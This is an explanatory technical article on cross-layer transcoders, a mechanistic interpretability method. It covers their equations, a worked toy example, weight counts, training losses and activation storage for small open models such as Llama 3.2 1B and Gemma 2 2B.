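# Cross-layer transcoders as a tool for finding interpretable features in small language models

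## Background: features, MLP layers and transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a neural network that researchers train to imitate a language model's MLP layers, described below, so that they can follow how the model gets from a prompt to its next word. The CLT imitates them using many units called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as a Polish surname or a year, and the links between features show how one concept leads to another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the method in full and applies it to the company's own models. Other researchers have since published trained CLTs for two small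 models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

### The residual stream

Both models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of about two thousand numbers in models of this size. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it. Researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream.

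Every layer makes two updates. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters the layer, then

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. In the prompt "The capital of Denmark is", attention might carry information about Denmark to the word "is", and MLP layers might turn "capital" and "Denmark" into "Copenhagen". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

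Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the property that makes transformers possible to analyse, because it lets a researcher split the model's output into contributions from individual components. (A rescaling step called normalisation comes before each component reads the stream, but for any one prompt it is roughly multiplication by a fixed number.) This split does not show what happens inside a component, so a researcher may know that the ninth MLP layer added a vector that favours "Copenhagen" without knowing how the layer computed it.

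### Neurons and superposition

Inside an MLP layer, one matrix maps the residual stream into a wider space, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of that space, and a second matrix maps the result back. The coordinates of the wider space are called neurons, and each layer has thousands of them. They seem like natural units of analysis because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. An ideal neuron for blue, for example, would be strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

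Most neurons are messier and often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A 2,048-dimensional space can hold only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, the overlaps do little harm and the model can represent many more concepts, but each neuron then takes part in many directions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every concept its own.

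If concepts correspond to directions and not to single neurons, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning a dictionary, a collection of directions much larger than the number of dimensions, and by rebuilding each activation vector $h$ from a handful of entries:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

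Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the feature activations that keeps most of them at zero for any given token. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active per token.

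Features found this way tend to be easier to name than neurons, but the dictionary is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features, so any one dictionary is best taken as one of several possible workable descriptions of the model.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE reconstructs the same activations it reads. When trained on the output of an MLP layer, it can show that a feature is present there, but not how the layer produced it. To find out, a researcher could train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, then test which input features activate which output features. These connections are hard to trace because they pass through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

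Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed where this goes wrong. Let $z$ be the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one, and $y$ the activation of the MLP layer between them. A standard estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

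The last factor is the slope of the MLP layer, which changes from one input to the next because the layer is nonlinear, so the estimate holds only for a single input. Suppose it shows that a feature for Polish surnames helped activate a later feature in one sentence. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active in other sentences where the later one stays off. Averaging over many sentences gives a general answer but no longer shows what happened in the original sentence.

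A transcoder has the same form as an SAE and a different target. It reads the MLP layer's input and predicts the MLP layer's output, so training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus the sparsity penalty, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. Once the transcoder takes the MLP layer's place, the neurons drop out of the path. The contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, becomes

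$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ reads. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the weights without running the model. If it is 0.5, and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, the later feature receives an input of 2; on a prompt where the earlier feature is off, it receives nothing from that source. The nonlinearity has not vanished, since each feature still has a threshold below which it stays at zero. But there is now one threshold for each feature a researcher cares about, in place of thousands of neurons in between. Paths that run through attention work in a similar way, provided one takes as given which positions the model attends to. Dunefsky and colleagues did not try to explain that choice.

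Their most convincing demonstration was a set of blind case studies on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. They picked transcoder features at random and tried to infer what each one responded to without looking at the text that activated it. For one feature, the links led back to earlier features for semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then checked the text and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

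The gain in traceability came with no obvious loss elsewhere. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small research model, raters judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders also matched or beat SAEs at preserving the model's predictions at the same sparsity. This second comparison may somewhat favor transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both.

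### How much better than neurons?

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with raw neurons, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. When they kept only a few units of one MLP layer, features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons did. Newer work has narrowed this gap. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had often mistakenly used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons in its middle. On Llama 3.1 8B, switching to those neurons made circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents") about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance as well, around 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour.

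In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that about half of all feature activity in the late layers comes from features that each read and write almost exactly the same directions as a single neuron. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that they studied most closely, such a feature acts as a more selective copy of its neuron and is typically active about a third as often. This fits their finding that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, while its weaker ones are much more mixed.

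Transcoders still have a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The better argument for a learned dictionary is that it separates a neuron's weaker, mixed activity and contains specific concepts that no single neuron isolates. The older argument that neurons are unreadable is too strong, at least for the late layers of a model.

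### Near-copies in layer after layer

Tracing a whole model this way requires a transcoder for every MLP layer. The standard approach is to train a separate per-layer transcoder (PLT) on each one. Because each PLT must reconstruct whatever its MLP layer adds to the residual stream, similar features can recur in many layers. If the stream already contains "Copenhagen" and the next two MLP layers each add a little more of it, both layers' transcoders need their own Copenhagen feature. Ameisen and colleagues found this in an 18-layer model built for research at Anthropic. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

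Such chains make a circuit tedious to read, and they break if one transcoder in the sequence lacks the relevant feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had already worked through a similar problem for SAEs on the residual stream. In their hypothetical example, two features persist through five layers and combine partway up to form a third. Separate dictionaries for each layer need 13 features and many arrows to describe these three concepts. They also suggested that, because the residual stream carries everything forward, neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel and build one feature together, in which case each separate dictionary captures only part of it.

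A CLT deals with both problems by letting a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaces the chain with features at layer 1. This simplification may misrepresent the model's computation, a risk that Lindsey and colleagues raised in 2024 and Ameisen and colleagues later illustrated with the same prompt. The PLTs also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT's circuit leaves out. If the model does compute that way, the CLT's shorter circuit is easier to read but less accurate.

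### Two small models

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, according to the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives its size as 1.24 billion weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and a width of 2,304. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion weights.

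Researchers choose models like these partly because the method needs access to every internal activation, which rules out models that companies offer only as a service. Size matters even more, because the number of weights in a CLT grows roughly with the square of the model's depth and the square of its width. Doubling both multiplies the number of weights by about sixteen. Running the model takes few resources by comparison. The Gemma experiments in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* ran on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. Barez and colleagues note that researchers mostly try out dictionary methods on models of one or two billion weights, such as Gemma 2 2B, before scaling the methods up.

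Small models can still do things worth explaining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B answered 80% of addition problems correctly and always chose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. It answered only 57% of a set of harder science questions correctly, so there is little point in looking in it for circuits of sophisticated reasoning. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that different models arrive at similar algorithms, and weaker evidence that they represent concepts internally in the same way. A circuit traced in Llama 3.2 1B may therefore not exist in larger models, and researchers would have to test for it there.

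## How a cross-layer transcoder is built

### From crosscoders to CLTs

The CLT descends from the sparse crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues published in October 2024. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers at once. Every feature has an encoder and a decoder at each of those layers, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' results before applying the nonlinearity:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l} h^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}.$$

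Here $h^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, and $f$ is the list of feature activations. A crosscoder needs only one feature for a concept that persists across layers, so a crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model reached a much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features.

This version is not useful for tracing a computation, because a feature's activation depends on every layer, including layers the model has not yet run. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls such crosscoders acausal, and calls a crosscoder causal if it predicts later layers from earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried a restricted design in which each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. The restricted crosscoder needed three to four times as many features to match the unrestricted one.

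The CLT keeps the one-layer encoder but predicts MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues reported only preliminary experiments with it and noted that it cannot imitate attention because it works on one token position at a time. They suggested three ways to handle attention: taking the attention pattern as given for each prompt, training a second crosscoder on the attention outputs, or building an interpretable substitute for the attention layers. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues used the first approach. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on their 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

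### The equations

A CLT has as many layers as the model it imitates. For each layer $l$ it computes

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat y^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}.$$

The vector $x^l$ is the residual stream at one token position, after the attention update and just before the MLP layer. If the stream is $d$ numbers wide and the CLT has $F$ features per layer, the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{l}$ has $F$ rows of $d$ numbers, one row per feature. The dot product of a row with $x^l$ is that feature's pre-activation, which measures how strongly the stream matches the feature's encoder direction. JumpReLU then sets weak matches to zero, which gives $a^l$, a list of $F$ activations that are nearly all zero.

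The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ holds the decoder vectors from layer $l'$ to layer $l$. Its column $i$ is the vector that feature $i$ of layer $l'$ adds to the prediction for layer $l$ when the feature's activation is 1. The sum runs over layers 1 to $l$, so the prediction for layer 1 uses only layer 1's features, and the prediction for the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B uses features from all 16 layers. With only the $l'=l$ term, the formula would describe a set of PLTs.

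Other descriptions differ in small ways that affect the code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training CLTs, adds a bias vector to each encoder and to each layer's prediction. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes features as contributing from the next layer onwards, but its pseudocode includes the feature's own layer, as the formula above does. A feature can contribute to its own layer's prediction because it reads the stream before that MLP layer runs. The exact reading point also varies, which matters because a CLT gives meaningful activations only on the kind of vector it received in training. The transcoders in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which Google built for its Gemma 3 models, read the stream just after normalisation. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists the larger CLT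 for Gemma 2 2B as reading the stream between attention and the MLP layer.

The predictions $\hat y^1, \dots, \hat y^L$ can replace all of the model's MLP outputs, while attention and the residual stream work as before. This gives the replacement model. Barez and colleagues still describe circuit tracing this way in their November 2026 survey.

### One feature, worked through

Take a model with three layers and a residual stream only two numbers wide. Feature $s$ sits in layer 1 of its CLT, with encoder vector $(1, 0)$ and threshold 0.5. At some token the MLP layer receives $x = (2, 1)$. The pre-activation is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 = 2$, which is above the threshold, so the activation of $s$ is 2. Each decoder vector of $s$, multiplied by 2, gives its contribution to one layer's prediction:

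| Layer | Decoder vector of $s$ | Contribution of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The prediction for a layer is the sum of the contributions of all active features. If layer 2 has one active feature of its own, which contributes $(1, 0)$, and nothing else is active, then $\hat y^2 = (0, 2) + (1, 0) = (1, 2)$.

The CLT computes the activation of $s$ once, so $s$ contributes $(0.5, 0)$ at layer 3 regardless of what attention adds to the stream in layers 2 and 3. What $s$ wrote at layer 1 stays in the stream without help from the later decoders, which predict further updates that the model's MLP layers make at layers 2 and 3. In total, $s$ adds $(1.5, 2)$ to the stream. A set of PLTs would need an active feature in each of the three layers to do the same.

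### When a feature counts as active

For a pre-activation $u$ and a threshold $\theta$, which each feature learns separately, the JumpReLU function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The older ReLU function keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero, so it treats weak matches differently from JumpReLU. If the stream in the example were $(0.4, 1)$, the pre-activation would be 0.4. JumpReLU would switch $s$ off, while ReLU would let it add a little to all three layers. A negative bias of −0.5 would switch off such weak matches in a ReLU feature, but it would also cut the strong activation from 2 to 1.5. Larger decoder vectors could make up for that loss at only one activation level. JumpReLU avoids the problem because it passes a value on unchanged or not at all. But training it requires an approximate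 gradient for the threshold, because the true gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets all others to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues applied it to each layer separately. With $K = 10$, this would allow at most 160 active features per token across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They also tried ranking the activations of all layers together, which lets some layers have more active features than others. Another variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active features per token over a batch.

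A drawback of TopK for circuit tracing is that a feature can switch off because others became stronger, even if its own input has not changed. A fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU, avoids this. The documentation for *decode clt*, a Python training library on PyPI, recommends training with BatchTopK and then converting the result to JumpReLU.

The published CLTs for small models use plain ReLU. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an open-source library for attribution graphs, lists two sets for Gemma 2 2B, which differ in the number of features, and one for Llama 3.2 1B. In these CLTs, a feature is active whenever its pre-activation, including the bias, is positive. The list of active features on a prompt may therefore contain many weakly active ones that a threshold would have removed. Using ReLU probably loses little accuracy, since JumpReLU had only a slight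 advantage when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2.

### Why a feature should write to several layers

Cross-layer transcoders are designed for the possibility that neighbouring layers build one feature together. Lindsey and colleagues called this cross-layer superposition, because it extends superposition from neurons in one layer to neurons in different layers. For example, a model with 16 layers could spread each step of a three-step computation over several layers.

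Suppose a neuron in layer 5 responds to Copenhagen and to copper, and a neuron in layer 6 responds to Copenhagen and to bicycles. Neither isolates the city, but the sum of their outputs does, because both neurons respond to Copenhagen and only one responds to copper or to bicycles. A CLT feature with decoders to both layers can represent this combined output.

There is little direct evidence for the cross-layer superposition hypothesis. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model, most features had their strongest decoder at one layer and faded in the layers before and after it, often gradually. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but they noted that it would also appear if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it.

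Growth in the residual stream is a plausible cause of amplification. In GPT-2 and several other model families, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same in their 18-layer model. Each component reads a normalised version of the stream, so information from an early layer shrinks relative to everything else unless later layers add to it again. A CLT can represent all of this repeated amplification with one feature.

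A feature can thus have many strong decoders either because several layers build a concept jointly or because one layer builds it and the others restore it. The CLT represents both cases in the same way, which makes circuits shorter but can hide steps that the model takes.

The crosscoder results do support giving each feature a separate decoder vector for each later layer. Feature directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even through layers where the feature remained strong. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the stream before an MLP layer with the layer's output, they found many features in both, often along different directions. A single fixed direction per feature could not represent these differences. In the toy example, the decoder vectors of $s$ for layers 1 and 2 are at right angles.

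Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

### Counting the weights

Every encoder and decoder matrix has $F \times d$ entries. There are $L$ encoders, one per layer. Features in the first layer need decoders to $L$ layers, those in the second to $L-1$, and so on down to one, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. Leaving out the biases, which are tiny by comparison, the total is

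$$N_{\text{CLT}} = \left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) F d.$$

In the toy model, feature $s$ has eight weights, two in its encoder and six in its decoders. One feature in layer 2 would have six weights, and one in layer 3 would have four. The total is 18, which matches the formula's $(3 + 6) \times 1 \times 2$.

A set of PLTs has $L$ encoders and only $L$ decoders, so a CLT with the same number of features is $(L+3)/4$ times as large, which is 4.75 times for Llama 3.2 1B and 7.25 times for Gemma 2 2B.

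| Model | Features per layer | Matrices in the CLT | CLT weights | PLT weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32,768 | 152 | 10.2 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 377 | 14.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98,304 | 377 | 85.4 billion | 11.8 billion |

The Llama CLT in the table would have about eight times as many weights as Llama 3.2 1B. The last row matches the larger published CLT for Gemma 2 2B, which has about 33 times as many weights as the model. Neuronpedia lists this CLT at 98k features per layer, and Hanna and colleagues describe it as having 2.5 million features in all.

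Decoders make up about 89% of the weights in the Llama case and 93% in the Gemma cases. A CLT's size is therefore less of an obstacle to using it than to training it, because each token requires only the decoder vectors of its few active features. By default, the circuit-tracer library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the graphics processor as needed, so memory use stays close to that of the model alone.

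Some published parameter counts are incomplete. Draye and colleagues report 27.4 billion parameters for a Llama 3.2 1B CLT with 98,304 features per layer, based on a formula that counts 136 matrices. The formula omits the 16 decoders that lead from a layer to itself, one per layer, although their equation for the predictions uses them. Including these decoders brings the total to 30.6 billion.

### Designs with fewer weights

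Since most of the cost lies in the decoders, the cheaper designs all reduce their number. The most thorough reduction that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried is the incremental CLT, also called weight-tied. Every feature number has its own encoder in each layer, but all the features that share a number also share one decoder vector into each target layer:

$$\hat y^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l} \sum_{l'=1}^{l} a^{l'}.$$

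If feature $s$ has a counterpart with the same number in layer 2, and their activations are 2 and 1, they share the decoder vector $(0, 1)$ at layer 2 and together contribute $3 \times (0, 1) = (0, 3)$. At layer 3 they share $(0.25, 0)$ and contribute $(0.75, 0)$. Because features with the same number share decoder vectors, and the program only has to keep a running total of their activations as it moves up the layers, an incremental CLT needs no more weights or arithmetic than PLTs with the same number of features. Training still takes more memory, because it has to hold the activations of all layers at once.

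The tie also forces $s$ and its counterpart to write in the same direction from layer 2 onwards, whatever their encoders detect. This works well for a concept that a model detects repeatedly as it moves up the layers, but badly for two unrelated concepts. On GPT-2, incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of weights.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also tried tying in the other direction, so that each feature has a single decoder vector for all the layers it writes to. To work well, this required a learned scale and offset for each target layer. Scaling can turn feature $s$'s layer 1 vector $(0.5, 0)$ into the $(0.25, 0)$ it needs at layer 3, but not into the $(0, 1)$ it needs at layer 2. The drift of feature directions in the crosscoder suggests that real features often need different directions at different layers. This variant did no better than incremental CLTs.

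A third idea, which Ameisen and colleagues proposed without testing, would allow for drift while adding relatively few weights. Each feature would have one decoder vector, and a linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all features, would convert it into the right direction for the later layer. For Llama 3.2 1B, each map would have 2,048 × 2,048 weights, and there are 120 pairs of different layers. At 32,768 features per layer, the whole CLT would have about 2.7 billion weights instead of 10.2 billion. This design assumes that all features drift in the same way between two layers. The crosscoder results cast some doubt on that, since the amount of drift varied considerably from feature to feature.

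The last option is to let each feature write only to a window of $K$ layers, starting with its own. This reduces the number of decoder matrices from $L(L+1)/2$ to $KL - K(K-1)/2$, which grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. A window of four layers would cut the Llama CLT from 10.2 to about 5.0 billion weights and the larger Gemma CLT from 85 to about 28 billion.

In the closest experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders whose features read and reconstructed only a local window of layers, hoping to find a window width that captured most of the benefit with much less compute. The loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, with no obvious stopping point. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full one trained with the same compute. Those crosscoders worked on the residual stream, where a feature persists even if no later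 layer adds to it. A CLT predicts only what each MLP layer adds, so its features may need to cover fewer layers. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still listed the question as open, along with two other ways to reduce the number of connections: giving cross-layer decoders only to features in certain layers, or only to a random subset of features.

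## How a cross-layer transcoder is trained and what it costs

### From text to a weight update

Training a CLT starts from a finished language model, whose weights stay fixed. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text and records the vectors that enter and leave the MLP in every layer, for every token. In Llama 3.2 1B, each token yields 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers, or 65,536 numbers in total. The CLT trains only on these vectors, so nobody has to label the text or list concepts in advance.

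The next step is to normalise the vectors, because a layer with unusually long outputs would otherwise dominate the total error. Anthropic's interpretability team scales its data so that the average vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the residual stream (about 45 for Llama 3.2 1B), according to its informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2025). When Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B for *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), they did this separately for each layer's inputs and outputs. They also discarded tokens whose vectors were more than 20 times the average length. Nearly all of these tokens were the first in a text.

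Most researchers then shuffle the tokens, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and make a batch less varied. It is unclear how much this matters. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final CLT, and they suggest that large batches reduce the need for shuffling.

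For each batch, the training program computes every feature's activation, adds up the decoder contributions, compares the predictions with the recorded outputs, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the three-layer example above, the prediction for layer 2 was $(1, 2)$. If the real MLP output was $(1, 2.5)$, the update could lengthen the decoder vector of feature $s$ for layer 2, or it could raise the activation of $s$. A higher activation would also change the predictions for layers 1 and 3, so the program has to train all the layers of a CLT together, while it can train PLTs one at a time.

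During training, the CLT always reads the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, errors in early layers change what later layers receive. Attempts to train for these altered inputs directly have not worked well so far. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. This reduced the divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens rather than reconstruction errors, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

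### The two losses

Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs to minimise the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\hat y^{l} - y^{l}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|\, a_i^{l}\big).$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, summed over layers. In the second term, $a_i^l$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $l$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ is the concatenation of all that feature's decoder vectors. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty rises as a feature becomes active.

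The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. The joined decoder vector of feature $s$ is $(0.5, 0, 0, 1, 0.25, 0)$, with length 1.15. With $c = 4$, the value Anthropic uses, an activation of 0.25 gives a penalty of about $0.82\lambda$, and an activation of 2 gives almost exactly $\lambda$. The total penalty is therefore close to $\lambda$ times the number of clearly active features.

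An older penalty, L1, grows in proportion to the activation, so it pushes even strong activations slightly below the values that give the best reconstruction. This problem is known as shrinkage. Anthropic reported that replacing L1 with a tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and squared error.

The penalty has to include decoder length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing any prediction. Joining the decoders also lets a feature write to many layers with little extra penalty. A feature that writes equally long vectors to four layers has a joined length only twice that of a feature that writes to one, and once tanh has levelled off, the extra length adds almost nothing to the penalty. Four PLT features writing the same vectors would each add a separate penalty. This difference helps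 CLTs reach low L0, but it may also favour shortcuts that the model itself doesn't take.

Anthropic suggests a $\lambda$ of around 10 to 20, so a clearly active feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that amount. For Llama 3.2 1B, this is about 0.03% to 0.06% of the total, because the normalised outputs of its 16 layers have a combined squared length of roughly 33,000 per token. Anthropic starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it steadily over the whole run.

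The L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces is hard to predict. Ameisen and colleagues could use the same $\lambda$ for CLTs of all sizes on their 18-layer model, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku they had to raise $\lambda$ for larger CLTs to stop L0 from growing. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds over all layers.

JumpReLU thresholds need an approximate gradient, so Anthropic treats the jump as a slope within a window two units wide, centered on the threshold. Feature $s$ has a threshold of 0.5, so any pre-activation between −0.5 and 1.5 helps determine whether the threshold should move. Anthropic also passes this gradient to the encoder weights.

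### Keeping features from dying

A feature that is never active contributes nothing to any prediction, so the squared error gives it no gradient and it stays inactive. These dead features take up as much memory as active ones.

Anthropic guards against this from the start by setting each feature's initial bias so that about 10,000 features are active per token. The slow rise in $\lambda$ then reduces that number gradually. A third loss, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, acts on features that are inactive:

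$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - u_i)\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|.$$

Here $u_i$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ its threshold. The term is zero for an active feature and grows as the pre-activation falls below the threshold. It raises the pre-activations of inactive features until they are active on some tokens, where the squared error can start to train them. Anthropic sets $\lambda_P$ to only 0.000003 because the term applies to nearly every feature on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a value ten times as large for some of their per-layer transcoders.

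Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the pre-act loss can keep useless features active, so a low count of dead features does not prove that a dictionary is good. They recommend tracking a moving average of how often each feature is active, which gives earlier warning than recording when it was last active.

Zhuo and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with a method called Cross-Layer TopK. It ranks every feature at a token by its activation times the length of its joined decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360 across Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. To revive dead features, they take the strongest features that have been inactive for about 8 million tokens and train them to predict the error that the active features leave. At the end of training, 3.2% of features were dead, compared with 41.2% in a JumpReLU CLT of the same size.

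That JumpReLU figure is weak evidence about Anthropic's recipe, since Zhuo and colleagues trained their baseline with a different penalty, which steers L0 towards a target. But Anthropic's tanh penalty can also produce dead features. In a GPT-2 run by Draye and colleagues that used it, the number of dead features grew as the sparsity coefficient rose.

Cross-Layer TopK also reconstructed the MLP outputs better. It left 27.1% of their variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for JumpReLU, which had more active features (452 per token). Most of the gain came from TopK itself, since a version that kept 10 features in every layer left 27.6% unexplained. When the number of features could vary by layer, most of the middle layers had 12 to 14 active features and the last layer had fewer than one.

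The same experiments also showed a drawback of training with BatchTopK and then converting to fixed thresholds. The unexplained share rose from 27.0% during training to 29.0% after the conversion, because the estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rarely active features.

### Storing the activations

At two bytes per number, the 65,536 numbers for one token of Llama 3.2 1B take up 131 kilobytes, so a billion tokens need about 131 terabytes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also give a figure of over 130 terabytes. The model's weights take up about 2.5 gigabytes at the same precision.

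One way to avoid this is to keep a rolling buffer of activations for about a million tokens (131 GB), draw random batches from it, and run the model to refill it when it runs low. Zhuo and colleagues generated activations this way for all 3.2 billion training tokens. They took at most 512 tokens from each text so that every batch mixed many sources. Draye and colleagues found that reading stored activations is faster than recomputing them, but writing them to disk takes time, so storing them saves time overall only if training uses each activation several times.

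CLT-Forge, their library, therefore compresses the stored activations. It rounds each number to one of 256 levels (8-bit integers), with one scale factor per layer, and then applies ordinary lossless compression. Draye and colleagues report that this cut the cache for a 300-million-token Llama 3.2 1B run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. These numbers are rough, since storing both vectors for every layer at two bytes per number would take 39 TB, and elsewhere they report a reduction of up to 3.6 times, not the five times implied here.

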